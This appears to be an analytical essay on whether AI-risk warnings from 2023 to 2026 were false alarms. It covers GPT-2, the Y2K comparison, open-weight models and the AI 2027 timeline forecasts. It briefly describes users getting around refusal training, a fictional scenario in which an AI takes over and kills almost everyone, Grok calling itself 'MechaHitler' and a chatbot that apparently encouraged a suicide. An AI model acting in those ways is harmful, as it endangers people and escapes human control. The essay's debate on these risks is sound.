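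This defence works for reporting and audits, but much less well for bans. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000, an audit costs 10, and destroying a useful model costs 10,000. If either measure would prevent the catastrophe, the audit is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 100,000, but destruction only when it is above 1 in 100. Demanding destruction at a given threshold therefore implies a danger 1,000 times greater than demanding an audit there does. A safe model must also be able to pass the screen, and none could meet The Future Society's standard of absolute trustworthiness.

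Even people who propose banning existing models may not think those models are dangerous. MIRI proposed a limit on computation that the leading models of the time far exceeded, but its post explaining the limit described those models as not "yet dangerous in the relevant sense". It wanted to limit computation because people learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. It also argued that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. One reader of the post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which a single H100, a common AI chip, could perform in 27 hours.

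Another reason for the low limit is that algorithms keep improving. MIRI cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, and expected any agreement to take one or two years. After two years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used.

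So the critics' inference fails in the one case where the authors stated their belief outright. But the limit would have a substantial downside. An ordinary company can afford a training run at the limit, which costs about a million dollars, and MIRI admitted that setting the limit too low would forgo a great deal of value. People may reasonably refuse to accept that loss when nobody can estimate how far away the danger is.

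The public seldom reads the explanation, and some of the labels are misleading. Most people who hear that a model on their phone is 84 times above something called the Danger Threshold will conclude that the person who named it thinks the model is dangerous, even though Miotti described his thresholds as "imperfect proxies" and wrote mainly about systems that would outperform human reasoning. The Centre for Future Generations made a milder version of the same mistake by calling everything above 10^25 FLOP "high-risk AI models". Advocates could avoid much of this confusion by stating how many of the models above a threshold they expect to be dangerous.

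### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of fairly fluent prose. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing, but did not mention mass death or loss of control.

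OpenAI called the delay an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence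 of misuse so far".

The delay probably prevented very little. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anyone could have used it to write fake news from then on, but no flood of fake news followed that year.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press. On the day of the announcement, The Guardian's headline read that the program "may be too dangerous to release, say creators", and Wired called it too dangerous to make public. Both fairly summarized OpenAI's decision to withhold the model for fear of misuse, but neither specified the danger, and people retelling the story soon left out "may be". Once people were arguing about extinction, many assumed that OpenAI had feared something similar in 2019.

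OpenAI deserves some of the blame. It briefed journalists before the announcement, and a dramatic refusal to publish made a better story than the model alone would have. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its work.

The warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, though a mild one that delayed researchers' access to the full model by less than nine months. It was still an early warning about the technology. After ChatGPT appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard identified more than 1,000 websites publishing AI-written news with little or no human supervision. Amodei, who had been a research leader at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, so the comparison with GPT-2 was hard to avoid.

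## The prevention-paradox reply and the Y2K comparison

OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 seems to have prevented very little. But when a precaution does prevent harm, the person who asked for it looks foolish because the harm never comes. AI safety advocates can use this prevention paradox to answer the charge of crying wolf. If companies and governments heeded the warnings of 2023, a few years without catastrophe don't show the warnings were wrong.

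Both sides cite the millennium bug, or Y2K, a fault that many people expected to disable computers on 1 January 2000. Critics remember it as the classic panic over nothing, while many advocates remember it as a disaster that programmers averted without thanks.

The term "prevention paradox" has two meanings. In 1981, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used it to describe how most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk, because so few people are at high risk. The newer meaning spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people questioned the restrictions because the predicted wave of infections had not arrived.

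### How precautions change the evidence

The alarmed forecaster in the earlier calculation gave each new model a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the calm one gave it 0.1%. A harmless release cut the listener's trust in the alarmed forecaster from 50% to 47%. Suppose now that the model's maker takes precautions that would remove nine-tenths of any danger. The alarmed forecaster's figure drops to 1% and the calm one's to 0.01%, so after a harmless release the listener's trust is

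0.99 / (0.99 + 0.9999) ≈ 49.8%.

The probability that the danger was real has hardly changed. If the precautions had removed all of the danger, that probability would not have changed at all, and critics could learn nothing from the absence of a disaster.

Advocates also can't learn from quiet years whether the danger was real, because they would see the same quiet years if they had persuaded everyone to guard against an imaginary one. The prevention-paradox reply can defend a warning against the objection that nothing happened, but it can't show that the warning was right. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, noticed that this favours people who recommend precautions. Those who called for a full repair could always credit it for the lack of problems, while anyone who had advised waiting risked blame for whatever broke.

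Advocates who use the prevention-paradox reply mostly state it in general terms or compare AI to Y2K. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, by a specialist in software maintenance, presents the bug as a real danger that engineers caught in testing. None of the best-known advocates seems to have claimed that a particular precaution prevented a particular AI catastrophe between 2023 and 2025.

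Several of those who gave the warnings have good reason not to claim that their warnings prevented harm. Häggström attributed the safe releases to the models being weak, and the Future of Life Institute never got the pause it asked for. The writer who searched Twitter for failed predictions accepts that programmers averted a disaster in 2000, but thinks the comparison with AI is bad because programmers knew how to correct a date, while nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent AI behave as intended.

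### The fault and its repair

Early programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. A program that works out ages by subtraction gets the right answer in 1999 for someone born in 1965, because 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 it gets 0 − 65 = −65. It might then reject the record, print nonsense, or carry on with the wrong number.

The thorough remedy was to store every year as four digits. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept the two-digit years but changed how programs interpreted them, for example by reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. Engineers could also test for faults before 2000 by setting a computer's clock forward.

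They found many faults. The former head of Deloitte Consulting's international Y2K work recalled in Gulf Times that one would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile system from firing. About one in ten Visa card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards until the machines worked. A software engineer who replied to one of Quiggin's articles had found faults in systems for pathology laboratories, where samples perish if testing is delayed.

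The public feared much worse. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalled fears of power cuts, failing water supplies, and bank records vanishing along with everyone's savings and debts. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and Slate collected estimates of worldwide spending that range from $300 billion to $500 billion.

When the date came, very little went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists late Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with emergency telephone lines in several places, and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. A patch meant to prevent the bug also stopped a group of American spy satellites from sending usable data for a while.

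The worst harm came to light months later. At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, an inadequately protected computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages when estimating their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, 150 women received wrong results between January and May 2000. Four had babies with Down's syndrome after the hospital told them their risk was low, and two others had late abortions. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd but thought they were seeing a different mix of women.

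The Sheffield case is good evidence that the fault could hurt people, but not that it could have caused civilisation to collapse, since one faulty system ran for more than four months without the rest of the country noticing.

### The countries that spent little

Most of the argument about Y2K concerns places where people did much less to prepare, of which Italy was the best known. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. In September a US Senate panel named Italy, China, Russia and several oil producers as likely sources of breakdowns that could "wash up on our shores", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

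Italy, Russia and most of Eastern Europe were fine, as were the great majority of small businesses and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to fail even briefly, and fixed the rest if they broke.

He also argued that people could have known this in advance. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. That implied roughly twice as many in 2000. But no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, even though some poorly prepared organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so Gartner's ratio implied no critical failures in 2000 either.

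The Senate committee, which thought the money well spent, admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that foreign governments had done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, using tools and lessons from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies had repaired their own sites and pressed their hosts to do the same. Where it was too late for repairs, organisations had put extra staff on duty or gone back to working by hand, and many had set their clocks back. The committee also thought countries were hiding problems. Thirty-two of them, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had found some.

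Others said the late starters depended less on computers. *Y2K aftermath* (CFO, 2000) made this point about developing countries and Russia, under a headline that called companies that had skipped the work "plain lucky". Quiggin accepted the explanation for very poor countries but thought it absurd for Italy, which had plenty of computers. He added that if Italy had managed by borrowing American tools at the last minute, Australia should have considered doing the same to save some of its 12 billion dollars.

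Quiggin is more convincing on the catastrophe and on much of the spending, and the committee's own figures support him. Chips built into machinery had prompted the most apocalyptic forecasts. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

But the comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody in any country had made repairs. Italy's banks and telephones were connected to countries that had done the work, and Italy borrowed their methods. No government properly studied the costs and benefits, and almost everyone who has judged the matter took a side before 2000. Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

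An advocate using Y2K to defend the AI warnings therefore has to match the evidence for the Y2K warnings. Y2K's defenders can explain exactly how the harm would have happened and show that engineers removed the cause in time. They also need a comparison with places where nobody removed it, to see whether things went worse there, but their evidence on this is poor.

### What companies and governments did from 2023 to 2025

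The warnings of 2023 did lead to precautions, or at least came before them.

| Precaution | When it began | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | Before 2023 | Users often found ways round it |
| Outside testing before release | GPT-4, by March 2023 | Testers could not block a release |
| Company safety frameworks | Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024 | Voluntary, and each company could rewrite its own |
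| Government safety institutes | Britain and the United States, November 2023 | They tested new models only with the companies' agreement |
| Stricter filters on biological questions | Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 | Too late for the models of 2023 and 2024 |

A safety framework is a company's published promise to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and to add protections if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. The filters are separate from the model and scan a conversation as it happens.

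Nobody paused, and most countries set no binding limits on how capable a model could be. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test them and take precautions, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out.

For biological weapons, it's fairly clear how a filter could help, by blocking information that an attacker could not have worked out alone. But the best filters arrived in mid-2025, so they can't explain the absence of a catastrophe in the two years before that. During those years the companies relied mainly on training their models to refuse, and people published ways around the refusals within days of a new release. It's hard to believe that this training alone prevented a catastrophe that the models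 could otherwise have caused.

The reply is weaker still for loss of control, where an AI pursues its own aims and people can't stop it. No company had a proven remedy for that. If no remedy existed, then prevention didn't save anyone, and either the models of those years were not dangerous in this way or the world was lucky. Companies may have learned from testing that a model was safe to release, which is useful, but testing doesn't reduce the danger if it finds nothing wrong.

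### Open-weight models as the comparison group

The closest AI equivalent to Italy in the Y2K comparison is the open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, as they did with the "Spicy" version of Llama 2, and filters on the developer's servers don't affect copies running on other people's computers.

These models were capable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, roughly matched GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Amodei said on the podcast ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet.

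People all over the world could run open models of GPT-4's class without working safeguards, and no catastrophe followed. This is strong evidence that GPT-4's own safeguards had not been preventing one.

OpenAI ran a more direct test before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" level of risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it was right to test what a model can do once somebody has removed the protections.

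The comparison is much less informative about the strongest closed models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and by late 2025 it put the gap at roughly three months. When Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 behind its new filters in May 2025, nobody could download an equally capable model without them, so we can't infer from the quiet summer that followed whether those filters mattered. That year's laboratory trial, run with the filters off, is better evidence, at least about beginners.

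Open models also benefited from other people's precautions, much as Italy did from American repairs. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, whichever chatbot the customer used. Attempts at biological attacks are so rare that a year or two without an attack is weak evidence here too.

The Y2K comparison understates the risk of open models in one respect. A hospital could repair its computer after the bug appeared, but Meta can't recall copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. People can keep improving those copies for years with extra training and better tools, so the model's harmless record so far covers only part of the time it will be available.

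On this evidence, prevention is a poor explanation for why no catastrophe happened up to the spring of 2025. Prevention may be part of the reason since then, at least for biological weapons, but nobody has shown that it is.

### The claim that the world was lucky

Advocates sometimes argue instead that companies took a real risk and got lucky, like a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. Labenz suggested this about GPT-4. That differs from prevention, where precautions avert the harm.

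The CFO's "plain lucky" was unconvincing because luck is a reasonable explanation for one escape but a bad one for hundreds. If each unprepared business in 2000 had an independent 10% chance of serious failure, all 30 businesses in a group would escape only about 4% of the time, and millions of small businesses did escape.

The same calculation limits how much luck can explain in AI. By the middle of 2025, companies had trained more than 30 models above the European Union's threshold. If each had carried an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of none would again be about 4%. At 5% each it would be about 21%, and at 1% about 74%. The models are much alike, so their risks are not independent, and a single fact about how such models work could make them all safe. Still, anyone who says that every large model carried a 10% risk must believe that we have been very lucky.

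Near misses would support the claim. Examples would be a serious attack that failed only because the attacker made a mistake, or a model that escaped its developers' control and stopped for reasons unrelated to their efforts. The record from 2023 to 2025 contains nothing so clear, though the incidents of 2026 are better candidates. Good evidence that the models lacked the necessary abilities would defeat the claim, and testers found a fair amount of such evidence for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

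### The claim that the danger was meant for later models

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* offers a third defence through a story about a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient trusts the doctor less after each dose, and he dies after taking 1,000 mg.

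The doctor never made a failed prediction, because "we don't know that this is safe" was true every time. The essay uses this to answer people who mocked SB 1047 because advocates had already worried about models trained with 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. (It gives the bill's threshold as 10^25, but the bill set it at 10^26.) The essay argues that AI will presumably be able to do serious damage at some level of ability, so it makes sense to keep checking whether AI has reached that level.

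For example, if a doctor is certain that one of the next ten doses will be the first toxic one, but has no idea which, the risk of the first dose is one in ten. After three safe doses, the risk of the next one has risen to one in seven, so each safe dose is a reason to be more careful.

That depends on how certain the doctor is. If there was a 50% chance that one of the ten doses was toxic, each dose starts with a 5% risk. After three safe doses, the chance that all ten are safe has risen from 50% to about 59%, but the risk of the fourth dose has also risen, to about 6%. The patient can worry a little less about the drug as a whole, but has almost no reason to worry less about the next dose. AI is more like this second case, since people disagree about whether larger models of the current kind will ever be able to take control from humans.

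The essay describes two cases in which the defence fails. One is a hypothetical pundit who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. She can't claim to be approaching a threshold, because nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election. The other is someone who is very confident each time, because they lose most of a listener's trust after a single failure.

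Researchers can test the claim by measuring models' dangerous abilities. It gains support if models steadily improve at relevant tasks, such as working alone for long periods or helping someone in a laboratory, and loses support if those abilities level off while companies keep building larger models. A model that was clearly superhuman in every area and easy to control would nearly refute it.

This defence also depends on what the advocate said at the time. Yudkowsky can use it for his forecast of mass death, because in 2023 he tied that forecast to superhuman AI. Clifford can't use it for his statement that people could use AI to make new biological weapons "today", and Stop AI can't use it for the danger it expected "any moment now" from models of GPT-4's class.

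The claim that the danger lay with later models conflicts with the other two defences, prevention and luck. If GPT-4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe, its safeguards did not prevent one and nobody was lucky to avoid one. An advocate can still hold that filters stopped some would-be poisoners in 2025 and that loss of control was always a problem for later, because those are separate dangers. But an advocate who uses all three defences for the same model and the same danger leaves it unclear what the warning was about.

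## How advocates dated and hedged their warnings, from Hinton to AI 2027

An advocate who says the warnings were always about later models should be able to show how much later they said the danger would come. The best-known advocates' statements range from ones that events could refute within a few years to ones that no passing date could refute.

### Ranges, refusals and no date at all

On 3 May 2023, two days after the news that he had left Google, Hinton wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." He meant the time until digital intelligence overtakes ours, which he had previously put at 30 to 50 years or more. His prediction will be wrong if such AI arrives before May 2028 or has not arrived by May 2043, and neither date has come. By the end of 2024, people were already naming him among those who had cried wolf.

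His range did not cover when harm would follow. A year later he told the BBC there was about an even chance that people would have to confront an AI trying to take over in 5 to 20 years. If nothing like that has happened by 2044, it will count against him but not discredit him. A listener who had given equal weight to his forecast and a sceptic's 5% should then lower their trust in Hinton from 50% to about 34%.

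In October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty co-authors, including Russell, wrote in a policy paper that "we must take seriously the possibility" of AI outperforming people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". That period ends in 2039, but the sentence will not be false if no such AI exists by then, because a possibility can deserve to be taken seriously and not come about. A group that large probably had to settle for wording that every member would sign.

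Yudkowsky refuses on principle to give a date. In their book, he and Soares say they think it is much easier to predict how building superhuman AI would end than when somebody will build it. His core claim would therefore be proved wrong only if somebody built a superhuman AI by present methods and people survived.

Yudkowsky has slipped into giving dates once or twice. In February 2024 he told The Guardian that the time remaining looked "more like five years than 50 years", and that it could be two years or ten. That remark will look poor by 2034. He also made a bet in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Critics sometimes cite the bet as a forecast, but its terms amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone who expected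 no catastrophe might accept.

Russell goes furthest in separating his warning from any date. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that he told Lovely the case for worry "isn't about imminence", so the passage of time alone can't refute it. A convincing method of keeping control over superhuman AI would answer him, and so would a good argument that nobody can build it. His position is consistent with his asteroid comparison, but it protects only people who argued that way at the time from the charge of crying wolf.

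### A warning from inside the movement

Shortly after the extinction statement, a researcher who shared the signatories' concern warned fellow advocates that their publicity had succeeded too early. The researcher thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, but colleagues outside the field were getting the impression from the news that it was close.

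The researcher imagined a 2028 in which AI has brought many benefits and some real harms, but nothing near a catastrophe. In that scenario, the alarm of 2023 looks silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on resource exhaustion, does to many people today. But the most dangerous period is only beginning, and politicians who lost face the first time are harder to persuade. The researcher wanted advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive and that it could well be more than a decade away. The researcher also wanted them to stop antagonising those who study AI's present harms, who were likely to look right in five years' time.

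Several people replied that the backlash would not come. Even if dangerous AI was 20 or 30 years away, they argued, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would think the warnings foolish. The researcher accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed, arguing that impressive and useful systems would make AI look harmless, and the public would conclude that the "doomers" had tried to hold up something wonderful. A third expected AI to cause enough visible trouble to keep people uneasy, citing a chatbot that had apparently encouraged a suicide.

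One person replied that campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change have kept the public worried for decades, although the worst outcomes they described have not happened. Another cited defenders of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, who forecast disaster from its repeal and suffered no obvious consequences when it did not come. These examples are encouraging for advocates, but they are the ones people remembered, and movements that collapsed after a false alarm are easier to forget. Climate campaigners could also point to rising temperatures.

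The accusation itself did not wait for 2028. Roose made it on stage about eighteen months after the researcher's warning.

### The scenario with 2027 in its title

Unlike Russell, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, published a scenario with specific dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain. AI systems take over the company's programming early in 2027, then its research, and by the end of the year it has an AI far more capable than any human. In one ending the AI kills almost everybody in 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time to stay in control.

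AI 2027 claimed much less outside its scenario. It predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

Nobody who wrote *AI 2027* had 2027 as a median, the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began drafting, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. His mode, the single most likely year, was still 2027, and a footnote on the website explained the difference. They considered setting the story a year later but decided against it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a four-in-five chance that events would go more slowly.

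Suppose a listener trusts two people equally, a forecaster who gave the AI 2027 scenario a 20% chance of happening on time and a sceptic who gave it 2%. If 2027 ends without the scenario happening, the listener's trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to about 45%. If the listener had taken the title "AI 2027" to mean the forecaster gave it a 90% chance, that trust would fall to about 9%.

Many readers probably took it that way. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and few are likely to have read a footnote about medians. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors later conceded that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between their two views. Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong record in forecasting competitions, defended the scenario's detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that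 working through a specific hypothesis is useful even if it is unlikely. His argument is a good defence of writing a detailed scenario, but a much weaker defence of naming it after a particular year.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The two forecasters have left an unusually full record. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) collects their old forecasts from posts, messages and surveys. They use a demanding definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

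| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's forecasts in the table give some support to the complaint that the end is always five years off. In December 2022 he thought AGI was about four and a half years away, and in January 2026 he thought it was almost five years away, so his predicted date had moved later by slightly more than the time that had passed. Lifland's predicted date moved earlier for most of the period. He thought AGI was almost 40 years away in 2021 and about nine years away in January 2026.

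In January 2026 newspapers reported the later dates, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Lifland and colleagues complained that several articles had compared his old mode with a new median, and had presented an online model's default output, which used Lifland's assumptions, as Kokotajlo's view. His median had moved by about two and a half years. Headlines had left out their hedges, as they had Clifford's, but Lifland and colleagues admitted that they hadn't displayed the old medians very prominently.

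Three months later both men brought their dates forward again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes most of the change to METR's time horizons. Both men had assumed that these doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. He had thought an AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace programmers, and he cut that to one year.

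Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a milestone they call the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI dates moved by about a year and a half.

The AI 2027 forecasters have now revised their forecasts in both directions, which is good practice when the evidence changes. But anyone scoring the forecasts has to pick one version. The fairest choice is the set of medians from April 2025, because people read, or should have read, those alongside the scenario.

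### Grading the first year

A detailed scenario also makes it possible to measure how far events lag behind it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65 and thought most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

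AI 2027's worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether an AI can fix real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the scenario's leading company, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. METR's time horizons for programming grew at almost exactly the pace of the team's underlying model, but at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, because the graph contained an error.

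Some of the predictions without numbers were hard to grade. The scenario had said that AI systems in normal use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users prompted it to. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a possible counterexample. They also admitted that their description of how companies train models was an easy prediction, because it was already true when they published it.

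The two forecasters graded their own predictions, which is a reason for some suspicion, but they chose the lower of two averages. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In the scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

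In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of progress to 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise came from changing what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the inaccurate one about software faults, along with the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. They also recorded some clear failures. The scenario had China consolidating its AI projects by the middle of 2026, and leading American companies secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, but neither had happened. The biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, which had not changed according to the survey they chose.

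### How their latest date could fail

Lifland and colleagues also introduced a simpler way of dating the automated coder. It starts from uplift in a special sense, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put this at 2 in the summer of 2026, thought it would need to reach 20, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19:

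log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

This gives a date in the spring of 2028, but the starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, while a METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought its result was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. If the true figure was 1.2, the same calculation gives about 33 months and a date in 2029. Researchers can still check the forecast before then by measuring programmers again after five months to see whether the gain has doubled.

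Brendan Halstead, the third member of the team, gave the forecast that will be easiest to score. He put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

But in the same update, the team made all its forecasts harder to refute by limiting them to the case where AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The team had a decent reason, since its members had been making different assumptions about government intervention without noticing. Still, if a law or a company's own caution slows development and the date passes, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was wrong.

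### Whether to give dates at all

Kokotajlo thinks advocates should make specific forecasts that can fail, and his own record gives him some evidence that he can do this well. In August 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten said a reader who missed the publication date might mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. He is impatient with people who treat GPT-5 as a refutation, and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest".

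Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Lovely she worries that very short timelines could lead to a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment" that would also hurt advocates who had never given a short date. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote the cautious paper of October 2023, expects people to treat the whole view as discredited if 2027 passes quietly.

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that Toner thinks AGI would justify putting a lot of people to work on it even if it were 30 years away. She thinks the important change is that experts who once expected AGI in many decades now mostly say it is a few years to 20 years away. Most of the people Lovely interviewed in 2025 said their expected dates had moved slightly later over the previous year.

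Her complaint has some force because the forecasters get the attention for a bold forecast, while everybody on their side shares the embarrassment if the year passes without incident. But an advocate who avoids dates runs into the other complaint, that nothing could ever prove the claim wrong. The best compromise is to give a date with a probability, and to put the probability where people will see it.

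The writer who searched Twitter for failed predictions would prefer that advocates make fewer forecasts. If dangerous AI might arrive by 2027, the writer argues, advocates can propose policies that would work in that case and admit that it may take far longer, since a plan for 2027 would hardly differ from a plan for 2028. This is sensible for adjacent years, but it helps less with measures that require large sacrifices, because how much people should sacrifice now depends on whether the danger is three years away or thirty.

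One reader of that writer's article wanted blunter warnings. This reader argued that hedged language suits researchers but makes urgent political action very hard to get, and that only technical experts hold overconfidence against anyone. Another reader put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90% and was willing to risk their reputation on it. Someone who believes the risk is 90% should say so, but the first reader's advice is bad for an advocate who thinks it is 10%, because it asks them to mislead people. The loudest claims that events had refuted the warnings came from the White House, so experts are not the only ones who notice overconfidence.

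### Whether worried people forecast better

The best evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought experts together with "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

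In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the questions that events had settled by then. Four were about AI progress. Three of these covered scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes of the four questions a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts' median date for Olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the experts had given a chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

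So the more worried group did better on AI, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred. This is some evidence against the claim that advocates habitually exaggerate how fast AI will improve. It doesn't show that worry made anyone more accurate, because the experts also knew more about AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute looked at individuals, it found no clear relationship between their accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. The comparison also rests on only four questions, all about what AI can do, and someone could answer those perfectly and still be wrong about whether AI will turn against humans.

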